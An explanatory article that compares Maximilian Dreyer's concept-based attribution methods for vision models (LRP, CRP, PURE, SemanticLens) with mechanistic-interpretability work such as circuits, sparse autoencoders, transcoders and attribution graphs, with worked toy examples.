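# Maximilian Dreyer's concept-based attribution and its relation to mechanistic interpretability

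## Attribution and circuits as two ways to explain a neural network

Maximilian Dreyer researches how to explain the inner workings of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. He belongs to Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin's explainable-AI group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. He defended his doctoral dissertation, *From local explanations to comprehensive mechanistic understanding of deep vision models*, on 3 March 2026, according to TU Berlin's dissertation list.

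Attribution and circuits come from two research traditions, explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability. XAI researchers have spent more than a decade building tools for local explanations, which account for a single prediction, such as why a network labeled a particular photograph a horse. Mechanistic interpretability is younger and took shape around Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Its researchers try to work out, component by component, what a trained network computes. Dreyer's methods grew out of XAI, and he now calls them mechanistic. Whether that is the right word depends on what one wants an explanation of a network to do.

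Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network multiplies each of the outputs (activations) of the units below it by a weight and adds up the products. The common ReLU unit then passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A modern network combines enormous numbers of these simple sums. Training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what any one unit will respond to.

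### Attribution and the LRP rule

An attribution method scores how much each input or internal component contributed to one output of the model. For an image classifier, the result is usually a heatmap over the image. Most of Dreyer's work uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which a team led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Samek developed in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. The institute calls it the first general method for systematically explaining neural decisions. That is a little generous, since heatmaps that use gradients to show a classifier's sensitivity to each pixel existed by 2014, though LRP works differently. In an early success that people in the field still retell, heatmaps showed that a well-performing classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in horse pictures.

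LRP starts from the output score and works backwards. Write $z_{ij}$ for what lower unit *i* feeds into upper unit *j* (in the simplest case, its activation times the connecting weight), and $z_j$ for the total that *j* receives. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, a paper on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, give the rule in this form:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

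Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, meaning its score, and unit *i* receives the share $z_{ij}/z_j$ of it. A lower unit normally feeds many upper ones, so its own relevance is the sum of everything that comes down to it. The procedure then repeats one layer further down, until it reaches the pixels. Because the shares of each unit add up to one, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the finished heatmap divides the original output score among the pixels. (Practical versions adjust the rule for different types of layer.)

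For example, if two hidden units have activations 3 and 1 and feed a ReLU unit through weights 2 and −1, their contributions are 6 and −1. The sum is 5, and since this is positive, the ReLU unit also outputs 5. If the explanation starts from this output, LRP gives the first hidden unit 6/5 × 5 = 6 and the second −1/5 × 5 = −1. The first unit's share is 120 per cent because the second unit's contribution is negative.

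Activation times gradient produces the same scores with less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, here 2 for the first unit and −1 for the second, so the products are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1. The scores match because, when a ReLU unit is active and its relevance equals its output, $z_j$ and $R_j$ cancel in the formula above and leave only activation times weight. For that reason, Dreyer and colleagues use activation times gradient as the default in PURE and describe it as a simple variant of LRP for ReLU networks. The gradient alone would give 2 and −1, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each activation, whereas LRP divides up the unit's actual output of 5.

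### Features, circuits and interventions

The circuits programme, which has a different aim from attribution, began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay proposing that single neurons and even single weights are worth serious investigation. The essay defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, though often one neuron is enough. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. The essay's claim that both can be "rigorously studied and understood" was deliberately speculative.

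Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. The researchers gave seven arguments that these units detect curves. Some were based on how the units respond to images. Photographs that strongly excite a unit contain curves at the expected angle, and when such a photograph is rotated, the unit gradually stops firing as its neighbour in the family starts. Other arguments were based on the weights. Strong positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors lie along the shape of the curve, which shows how the unit builds its response. In the last and most demanding test, the researchers set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. They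 also acknowledged that they did not know the role of many smaller weights, and that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Read this way, the toy unit computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two activations. *a* excites the unit, *b* inhibits it, and the output is zero whenever *b* is more than twice *a*. The formula covers every input, including untested ones, whereas the scores 6 and −1 apply to only one. It can also be used to predict what will happen if someone interferes with the unit.

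Intervention has since become the field's main test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey of the field, requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. The simplest intervention is ablation, which in its most basic form sets an activation to zero. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, lets the rest of the network recompute, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the output depends on something that component carries. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, traces the first uses of patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, although a popular guide credits a later one.

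In the toy case, setting the first activation to zero makes the sum −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output therefore falls from 5 to 0, an effect of 5, although the activation's score is 6. Setting the second activation to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, which matches its score of −1. Patching the first activation from 3 to 1 lowers the output by 4, as its gradient of 2 predicts. The mismatch appears only when a change pushes the sum below zero, because the gradient gives the slope only on the positive side of the ReLU's bend.

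Both figures are correct. Six is the relevance assigned to the first unit in explaining the output of 5, and five is how much the output falls if that unit is removed. It is a mistake to read the first figure as the second, and the two can differ by much more than one. Suppose the second hidden unit had an activation of 7 instead of 1. The sum is then −1 and the output 0. There is no relevance to propagate and the gradient is also zero, so both methods score both hidden units at zero. Yet removing the second unit would raise the output to 6, because, as the weights show, that unit was keeping the ReLU's input below zero.

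The example makes circuit analysis look easier than it is. Reading a formula off two weights takes a moment, but Olah and colleagues wrote of spending thousands of hours on neurons and their connections in a single vision model. Patching needs a new run for every component tested, while a backward pass scores all of them at once, and Fraunhofer HHI points out that LRP remains efficient for language models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues favour mechanistic analysis where much is at stake, but they count researcher time and slow iteration among its drawbacks.

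### What "mechanistic" means

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from heatmaps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interpretability in 2020 mostly meant saliency methods for image classifiers, among which they count LRP, and a series of critical papers had made researchers wary of these methods. Olah has since confirmed more than once that this was the reason for the new name. The term was therefore originally meant to exclude the family of methods that Dreyer's methods descend from.

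The term "mechanistic" has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use. Under the narrow technical meaning, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the model's internal representations. Merely correlating activations with inputs would not qualify. Their example is the induction head, a component of language models that helps continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed the earlier "A". The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The other two meanings are cultural. "Mechanistic" can refer to any work from the community that formed around Olah's research and the AI-safety forums, or to interpretability research as a whole, now that the label attracts students and funding.

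Dreyer's work meets the broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability because it scores and describes internal components. It comes from outside the community that the narrow cultural definition picks out, but that reflects academic networks rather than methods. Only the causal definition is worth debating, and the field itself has applied it inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic research rarely mentions causality. They also describe a stricter proposal, which requires an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output, and note that it would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads. Mechanistic researchers have also returned to using gradient-based attribution as one of their tools.

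Dreyer and his co-authors treat the two traditions as compatible. In PURE they call mechanistic interpretability a "sub-field" that developed out of XAI research on neurons and their interactions. Fraunhofer HHI lists a later paper with Dreyer as first author, on a system for searching and auditing a model's components, that has "Mechanistic Understanding" in its title. Dreyer's dissertation presents a framework meant to be mechanistic, comprehensive, scalable and actionable. By "mechanistic" he means that the explanations give insight at the level of components. The framework is comprehensive because it combines several kinds of explanation, such as scores for components and pictures of what they respond to. It is scalable because it summarises explanations over whole datasets and flags outliers, whereas most earlier approaches needed a person to inspect explanations one at a time. It is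 actionable because the findings can be used to correct the model. Dreyer includes intervention under this last aim, as a way of repairing a model, and not in his definition of "mechanistic".

In *Artificial intelligence*, Samek divides explainability research into three waves, which move from single predictions to the model itself to a holistic understanding. He says the second wave's methods form the basis of mechanistic interpretability, and he names two. Activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a neuron most. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the extension of LRP that he built with Dreyer and others, explains predictions through internal components. The claim holds up well for activation maximisation, which Olah and colleagues used for the first of their seven arguments about curve detectors. It doesn't hold up for CRP, because the CRP paper came out in a journal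 in 2023, three years after *Zoom In*. CRP is better described as related to mechanistic interpretability than as a basis for it.

Other authors draw the boundary differently, and not always consistently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) places mechanistic interpretability inside XAI but defines it in opposition to feature attribution, using LIME and SHAP as examples. Both methods treat the model largely as a black box and score its inputs, so they are easier to contrast with mechanistic interpretability than LRP, which passes through every layer. The paper's taxonomy also includes "observation-based" mechanistic methods, which inspect gradients or trace the flow of information through a network without changing anything, and this description seems to cover LRP. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) is stricter,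 requiring explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) adopts an account from the philosophy of science in which explaining a mechanism means breaking it into parts, finding out which part performs which operation, and sometimes putting the parts back together in a model. Rabiza counts LRP among the techniques that help break a network into parts, but doubts that saliency methods alone give a complete mechanistic explanation. The patterns these methods find are candidates, and intervention is one way to test whether they are genuine. Barez and colleagues take a similar position. They class concept-based methods as "not mechanistic without causal intervention", but accept that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic work once researchers apply it to internal representations, as Dreyer does.

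The word "circuit" has come to be used more loosely in the same way. For Olah and colleagues, the edges of a circuit are the network's weights, which are the same for every input. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a later usage, where a circuit is a group of components that closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task. In PURE, the nodes and edges are relevance scores, so a circuit shows what contributed to a neuron's activation on particular images. Dreyer and colleagues judged these circuits by how well they sorted the images that most strongly activated a neuron into visually coherent groups. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences between images, but it doesn't show how the neuron's activation would change if the edges were removed.

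## Dreyer's case for explaining predictions through concepts

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that the usual explanations of an image classifier are each incomplete. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered for a prediction, but not what the network detected in them. Pictures of what a neuron responds to show what the network can detect, but not whether it used that ability on a particular image. Reduan Achtibat and Dreyer are equal first authors of the paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

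Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a photograph that a network labels a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. A viewer can't tell from this whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Heatmaps of other birds are little help, because they almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. Achtibat and colleagues want an explanation that identifies the features the network used and also locates them in the image. They call it "glocal" because it answers both a local question (what mattered for this prediction) and a global one (what the network's components encode).

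### How CRP works

In a convolutional network, a filter scans the whole image for one pattern, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. CRP treats each channel as one concept. The authors acknowledge that this is a simplification, since several filters may encode a concept together. Most of their experiments use versions of VGG-16, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo dataset.

CRP adds a mask to the LRP rule:

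$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\theta)$$

Here **x** is the image, and *θ* holds the conditions set further up the network, such as the output class "dog". The set *θ<sub>l</sub>* lists the channels chosen in layer *l*, for instance one that responds to fur. The term *δ<sub>jc</sub>* is 1 if unit *j* belongs to channel *c* and 0 otherwise. Only the chosen channels therefore pass their relevance down, in the usual shares. If a layer has no conditions, all its channels do.

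In the earlier toy network, the two hidden units had relevance 6 and −1. Conditioning on the first unit sends only the 6 down to the pixels, and conditioning on the second sends only the −1. The two heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, with its total of 5. CRP separates scores that LRP sums, but it doesn't correct them, so any error in the LRP scores carries over.

Summing a channel's heatmap over all pixels gives that channel's contribution to the prediction. For the flicker, the most relevant feature is a dotted texture on the bird's torso, which was easy to miss in the ordinary heatmap. Channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" account for much of the relevance on the head. The authors say that these names are their own interpretations of example pictures.

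Channel scores can also distinguish channels that respond to similar inputs. In one layer, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. When the input is a remote control, the two channels for round buttons get mostly positive relevance for the class "remote control", while the one for keyboard layouts gets negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs are almost reversed. The fourth channel also responds to the remote control but gets little or no relevance for either class, although it is highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Someone who looked only at what activates these channels might well have grouped all four into a single "button" concept.

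### Choosing pictures by relevance

To show what a channel encodes, researchers usually pick the images that activate it most, which is called activation maximisation. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images where the channel is most relevant to an output class, because a channel can respond strongly to an image without contributing much to the output. They call this Relevance Maximization (RelMax). In the simplest version, they rank images by the sum of the channel's relevance over all positions, rather than the sum of its activations.

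The two methods often select different pictures. For one channel, RelMax selects bow ties and neckties whether it ranks pictures by sum or by maximum. Ranking by the channel's single highest activation also selects ties, but ranking by summed activation selects rounded shapes and orange objects. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the choice between sum and maximum affected RelMax's picture sets less than it affected those selected by activation. This stability is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that RelMax's pictures explain a channel better, which the authors concede is hard to measure.

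RelMax can also sort the pictures by class. One channel's examples are mostly red things, and the classes that rely on it most are "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". But RelMax leaves out patterns that activate a channel without affecting the classes under study. This hardly matters for understanding past predictions, but it could matter for predicting how the channel will behave on unfamiliar images.

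### Breaking a concept into smaller ones

CRP can also start from a channel in the middle of the network and trace which channels below contributed to it. The authors do this for a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater. Channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16 is relevant to the prediction, and its example pictures show animals on branches. One masked backward pass gives the relevance that this channel distributes to each channel in the layer below. The authors keep the two strongest channels, then run a separate pass through each to reach the next layer down. A single pass would add their contributions together, making it impossible to tell which path each had taken.

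In the resulting graph, "animal on branch" splits into concepts for the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and concepts for the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". The width of each edge shows how much relevance flows along it. In a similar graph for a leopard, a channel that the authors labelled "animal in dry grassland" draws mostly on vegetation but partly on a concept for spots, so it isn't purely a background detector.

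Achtibat and colleagues say such graphs reveal how a network composes concepts, but each graph shows this for only one image. Its edges are relevance scores for that image, unlike the fixed weights in the circuits of Olah and colleagues. Achtibat and colleagues also note that different paths may activate the same filter. Some explanations remain unclear. For a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels were located on the animal's face, but the researchers could not work out what these channels contributed.

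### Switching channels off

The paper's best-known case concerns a shortcut. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The channels with the most relevance inside this band responded to white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images selected by RelMax were more specific and showed written characters.

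The authors then set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The filters had contributed to the prediction "safe" but had not decided it, so the network must also have used other features. In a photograph labelled "swimming trunks", which shows a man standing in water, the most relevant channels responded to skin, hair, his upper body and the water. By contrast, confidence in this prediction fell quickly once the authors switched off the channels for bare skin. In both cases they used relevance to find suspicious channels, but they needed the intervention to determine whether the prediction depended on them.

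One of the watermark filters, number 361, was also highly relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Photographs in those classes carry similar watermarks, often too faint to notice. But the same filter also responds to whiskers in puma images and threads in spiderweb images. Deleting it would remove a shortcut from some classes and a legitimate feature from others, so the paper suggests correcting each class separately.

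They also tested the relevance ranking on 250 random images, using a late layer with 512 channels. On average, the top 100 channels carried 95 per cent of the relevance in favour of the prediction. Switching off only the top 20 lowered the output by 95 per cent. When they switched off channels from the bottom of the ranking instead, the output held up until only a handful remained. This is good evidence that relevance identifies the group of channels a prediction needs, though the test doesn't check the size of each score.

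Another experiment resembles activation patching. A network for classifying skin lesions had learned to use the colourful plasters that appear in some of its training images. Copying the activations at the location of a plaster into 160 images without one raised the score for ordinary moles more than that of any other class. It also raised the relevance of the plaster channels. But the copy included every channel at that location, so the experiment confirms the influence of plasters as a whole, not the contribution of any one channel.

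### The user study

In September 2022 the group tested whether CRP helps people without a technical background. They trained two classifiers on images with a thick black border. Cropping out the border lowered the target class's score by an average of 31.2 per cent for one model, which had learned to rely on the border, and 0.3 per cent for the other. The correct answers for the test therefore came from this intervention, not from an attribution method.

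Each of the 125 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw explanations from only one of five methods, with 25 people per method. Each judged whether the border had influenced the prediction in 14 examples, seven from each model. The alternatives to CRP were LRP, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a baseline image and the real one), SHAP (which hides parts of the image) and Grad-CAM (which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer).

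| Method | Accuracy (%) | Self-rated confidence (%) | Rated clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| LRP | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

With CRP, participants recognised 89.1 per cent of the cases where the border mattered (the true positive rate) and 72.6 per cent of those where it didn't (the true negative rate). The corresponding figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Participants using Integrated Gradients did about as well as they would have by guessing, but they were the most confident.

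CRP's lead is large, and the comparison with LRP is the most informative. Since CRP only splits up LRP's scores, the 24-point gap must come mainly from how it presents them. It isn't clear which part of the presentation helped. The CRP group saw separate heatmaps and example pictures, but also a suggested name for each concept. A captioning system generated these names, and the authors refined them where necessary. The other groups got no such names. CRP also received the lowest clarity rating, though its difference from Grad-CAM is within the margin of error.

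The task was also easier than a real investigation because the question told participants which artefact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues mention this limitation and leave the search for unknown flaws to future work. The study shows that CRP helps people check a suspicion they already have.

### From single predictions to whole models

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) extend the method from single predictions to classes. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) describes how to collect the concept relevance scores of a class's training images and group them statistically. The centre of each group is a prototype, which represents a typical way of reaching that class. Researchers can then compare a new prediction with a prototype to see how it differs. One flamingo prediction, for instance, relied more than usual on water and less on redness.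 Prototypes can also expose shared flaws. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark.

SemanticLens goes further by automating much of the work of interpreting components. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can inspect every neuron of a large network by hand. Dreyer and Jim Berend are equal first authors. The preprint dates from January 2025, and the article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 14 August, according to Fraunhofer HHI. The figures below come from the preprint.

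For each neuron, the system collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. This returns to choosing examples by activation, which the CRP paper had criticised. The system then feeds the crops to CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space, and averages the resulting vectors into one for that neuron.

About 30 crops are enough for a stable average. A user can then search for neurons by typing a word. The system ranks neurons by how similar their vectors are to the word's vector, after subtracting their similarity to an empty text. To label a neuron, it picks the closest entry from a list the user supplies, or leaves the neuron unlabeled if nothing fits.

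An audit needs two such lists, one of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. Each neuron gets a score for its best match on either list, and CRP measures how relevant the neuron is to the class. Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate this with the class "Ox" in a ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. Their valid concepts include curved horns and a wide muzzle, and their spurious ones include palm trees and carts.

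The attribution graph for "Ox" works like the bee-eater graph, except that its nodes are groups of neurons with the same label. It shows that the network uses a wheel concept, presumably because many oxen in the training images pull carts. Some relevant neurons matched no label. When the authors looked at these themselves, they found concepts for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which correlate with oxen in the dataset. The abstract describes the system as "operating without human input", which is too strong, because people wrote the lists and found three of the most interesting concepts.

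To test whether the spurious concepts affect the output, the authors generated images that contained them but no ox. They measured how well the network's "Ox" score separated these images from real ox photographs, using the AUC, which is the probability that a random ox photograph scores higher than a random generated image (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.98 for images with an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone. It fell to 0.91 for images with all three, and "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of those images.

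So a single palm tree rarely makes the network classify a scene as an ox. The tree could still have some effect despite the high AUC, but measuring it would require comparing the same scene with and without the tree. The top-five result is more worrying because it shows that background features can together put "Ox" among the top predictions when there is no animal in the picture.

Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 further classes and found that the network used spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". But a class falls short of full alignment if even one relevant component is outside the list of valid concepts, and the audit doesn't show how often such a component changes a prediction.

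In the preprint's medical example, a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma relied on red skin and plasters as signs of other conditions, and on rulers as a sign of melanoma. The authors removed 40 neurons they had labelled as encoding such artefacts, out of 512 in the penultimate layer. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 per cent. Only retraining on altered images made the network much less sensitive. The audit had identified real artefacts, but the labelled neurons accounted for only a small part of the network's dependence on them.

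## Neurons, learned features and circuits

CRP treats every channel as one concept, but polysemantic neurons respond to several. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, one neuron near the output responds to both printed letters and orcas. CRP can give this neuron a valid relevance score, but the score doesn't show which of the two patterns the network used. The heatmap may show this for a single photograph, but it is less helpful for summaries over many images. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's example crops, so the result for this neuron describes neither letters nor orcas.

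Dreyer's group first tried to split such neurons. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly looked for better units to replace them, and Dreyer's group adopted one of these replacements in 2025.

### Splitting a neuron with PURE

PURE, from 2024, rests on the hypothesis that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits share it. Dreyer and colleagues therefore look at what feeds the neuron. They take the 100 ImageNet test images that activate neuron *k* most. For each image, they compute how much every neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to that activation:

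$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

*A* stands for activation, so this is the same activation-times-gradient method, used to explain a neuron instead of the network's output. It gives each image a list of scores, one per lower neuron. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists into a preset number of groups, usually two, by their distance from each group's average. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own circuit. The researchers assign a new image to the group whose average is closest to the image's scores.

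In this way, PURE separated the letters from the orcas in one neuron and lipsticks from boars in another. An earlier method clusters the images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, which reflect everything in the photograph. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, those activations also vary with irrelevant things like airplanes and boats. PURE's scores are mostly unaffected by such things because they cover only the inputs to that neuron.

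Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods by cropping each image to the part that mattered for the neuron, encoding the crops with CLIP, and measuring distances within and between groups. PURE produced better-separated groups on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, for every number of groups from two to five. Its groups were nearly as well separated as those produced by clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a separate image encoder.

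The result is consistent, but it relies on distance in CLIP's embedding space to measure how similar images are, which is not always the right measure. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, including toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in different groups, although the network apparently treats them as one pattern. The paper discusses this case and raises the question of whether the goal should be visual or semantic separation.

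K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so a split isn't evidence that a neuron has two circuits. Judging by the CLIP distances, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer gained much from being split. Others seem to encode three patterns, which two groups do not separate properly.

The circuits extend only one layer down, and the paper doesn't report ablating them. A direct test would be to silence the lower neurons that feed the "letters" group and check whether the neuron stops responding to letters but still responds to orcas.

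### Learned features and Anthropic's graphs

Many researchers suspect that polysemanticity comes from superposition, where a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If so, splitting neurons one at a time can't fully isolate a concept, because part of it is encoded in other neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for units that cut across neurons. It is an auxiliary network, trained after the model, that rewrites the model's activations **x** at one point as

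$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Each feature *j* has a fixed direction **v**<sub>j</sub> and an activation *a<sub>j</sub>*, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term **b** is the same for every input, and **ε** is what the SAE does not reconstruct. Anthropic's researchers helped establish the method for language models in 2023. OpenAI's researchers followed in 2024 with top-*k* SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero.

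A circuit consists of features and the links between them. These links are hard to establish because there is usually an MLP (the block of ordinary neurons in each layer of a language model) between two SAE features, and the gradient through it changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do. PURE's circuits have the same limitation.

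Their alternative, the transcoder, learns to imitate the MLP's output instead of reconstructing activations. One transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is then the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, times a fixed number that the researchers can compute from the learned weights. Transcoder features seemed no less interpretable than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each type, the researchers found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

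Anthropic built its circuit tracing on this idea. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained "cross-layer" transcoders, whose features can write to all later MLPs, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph from the input words through the active features to the next word. When an 18-layer test model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the graph shows features for the three words feeding features that promote their first letters. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

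$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *w* is the gradient of *t*'s input with respect to *s*'s activation, with the model's attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. This is activation times gradient, the same kind of score that PURE uses. Dreyer's papers don't point this out, but it narrows the disagreement. Anthropic's graphs differ from PURE's mainly in which units they connect and in how far they extend.

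Holding those parts fixed makes the edges add up exactly to each feature's input, but only in a replacement model that approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. When they study one prompt, the researchers add the errors back so that the replacement's outputs match the original's, though the mechanisms may still differ.

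They therefore check the graphs by intervening in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Perturbing the replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged more in later layers. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one word to another. Even so, this is a much harder test than any applied to PURE's circuits.

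### OpenAI's sparse weights and the return of neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues object that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect the chosen abstraction. They changed the model instead, training small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The nodes of a circuit are then individual neurons and channels, and its edges are the remaining weights, much as in OpenAI's vision circuits of 2020.

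For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task while all other nodes stayed at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss, and deleting them badly damaged performance. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges.

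Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors, and the model did fail on longer lists.

The drawback is that this approach requires training a new model. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient and unlikely to reach frontier capabilities, but they have preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) extends the analysis to single weights.

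Researchers may also have dismissed ordinary neurons too early. The 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons, found with gradient-based attribution, was enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. This strengthens the case for neuron-level methods like CRP, though a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons.

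### SAEs and attribution together in CLIP

Dreyer's group moved towards learned features in a study of CLIP, *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025). *From What to How* argues that SAE studies of such models show what features encode but not how they drive predictions. The criticism is limited to vision research, since the paper acknowledges that others had already combined SAEs with attribution patching in language models, and it adopts both methods.

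CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vector of a text such as "crane". Its output *y* is their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths. Attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate how much *y* would change if each feature were set to zero:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

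So when the replacement value is zero, attribution patching is the same as activation times gradient, a formula that attribution researchers and circuit researchers had arrived at under different names.

A popular alternative, the Logit Lens, projects a feature's direction straight onto the output, as if no other feature were active. For CLIP, that means taking the cosine similarity between the feature and the text. Dreyer and colleagues derive how the two are related. Leaving out CLIP's final normalisation layer, the score is

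$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}\Big(\text{LogitLens}_j - y\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The factor in front accounts for how strong the feature is in this image. The subtracted term corrects for the other features.

Suppose an image vector consists of two features at right angles, with activations 3 and 4, and the text points exactly along the first. The image vector has length 5, so *y* is 3/5, or 0.6. The Logit Lens scores the features 1 and 0, as if the second were irrelevant. The corrected scores are about 0.38 and −0.38, the negative score meaning that the second feature makes the image less similar to the text. Removing the second feature would raise *y* by 0.4, close to the gradient estimate. Removing the first would lower *y* by 0.6, much more than the estimated 0.38.

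The faithfulness test used 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Dreyer and colleagues set the ten highest-scoring features to zero one after another and recorded how far the similarity fell. They also started with every feature at zero and restored the top ones. According to the main text, activation times gradient gave the largest drop and the fastest recovery.

The appendix reports more mixed results. For deletion, the Logit Lens multiplied by activation did about as well as the proposed score, and Integrated Gradients generally did better once many features were removed, but required several times as much computation. The correction term matters more for insertion. When the researchers averaged scores over random images instead of images of the class in question, the plain Logit Lens did best. The proposed score is still a good default for explaining a particular image, and it requires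 little computation.

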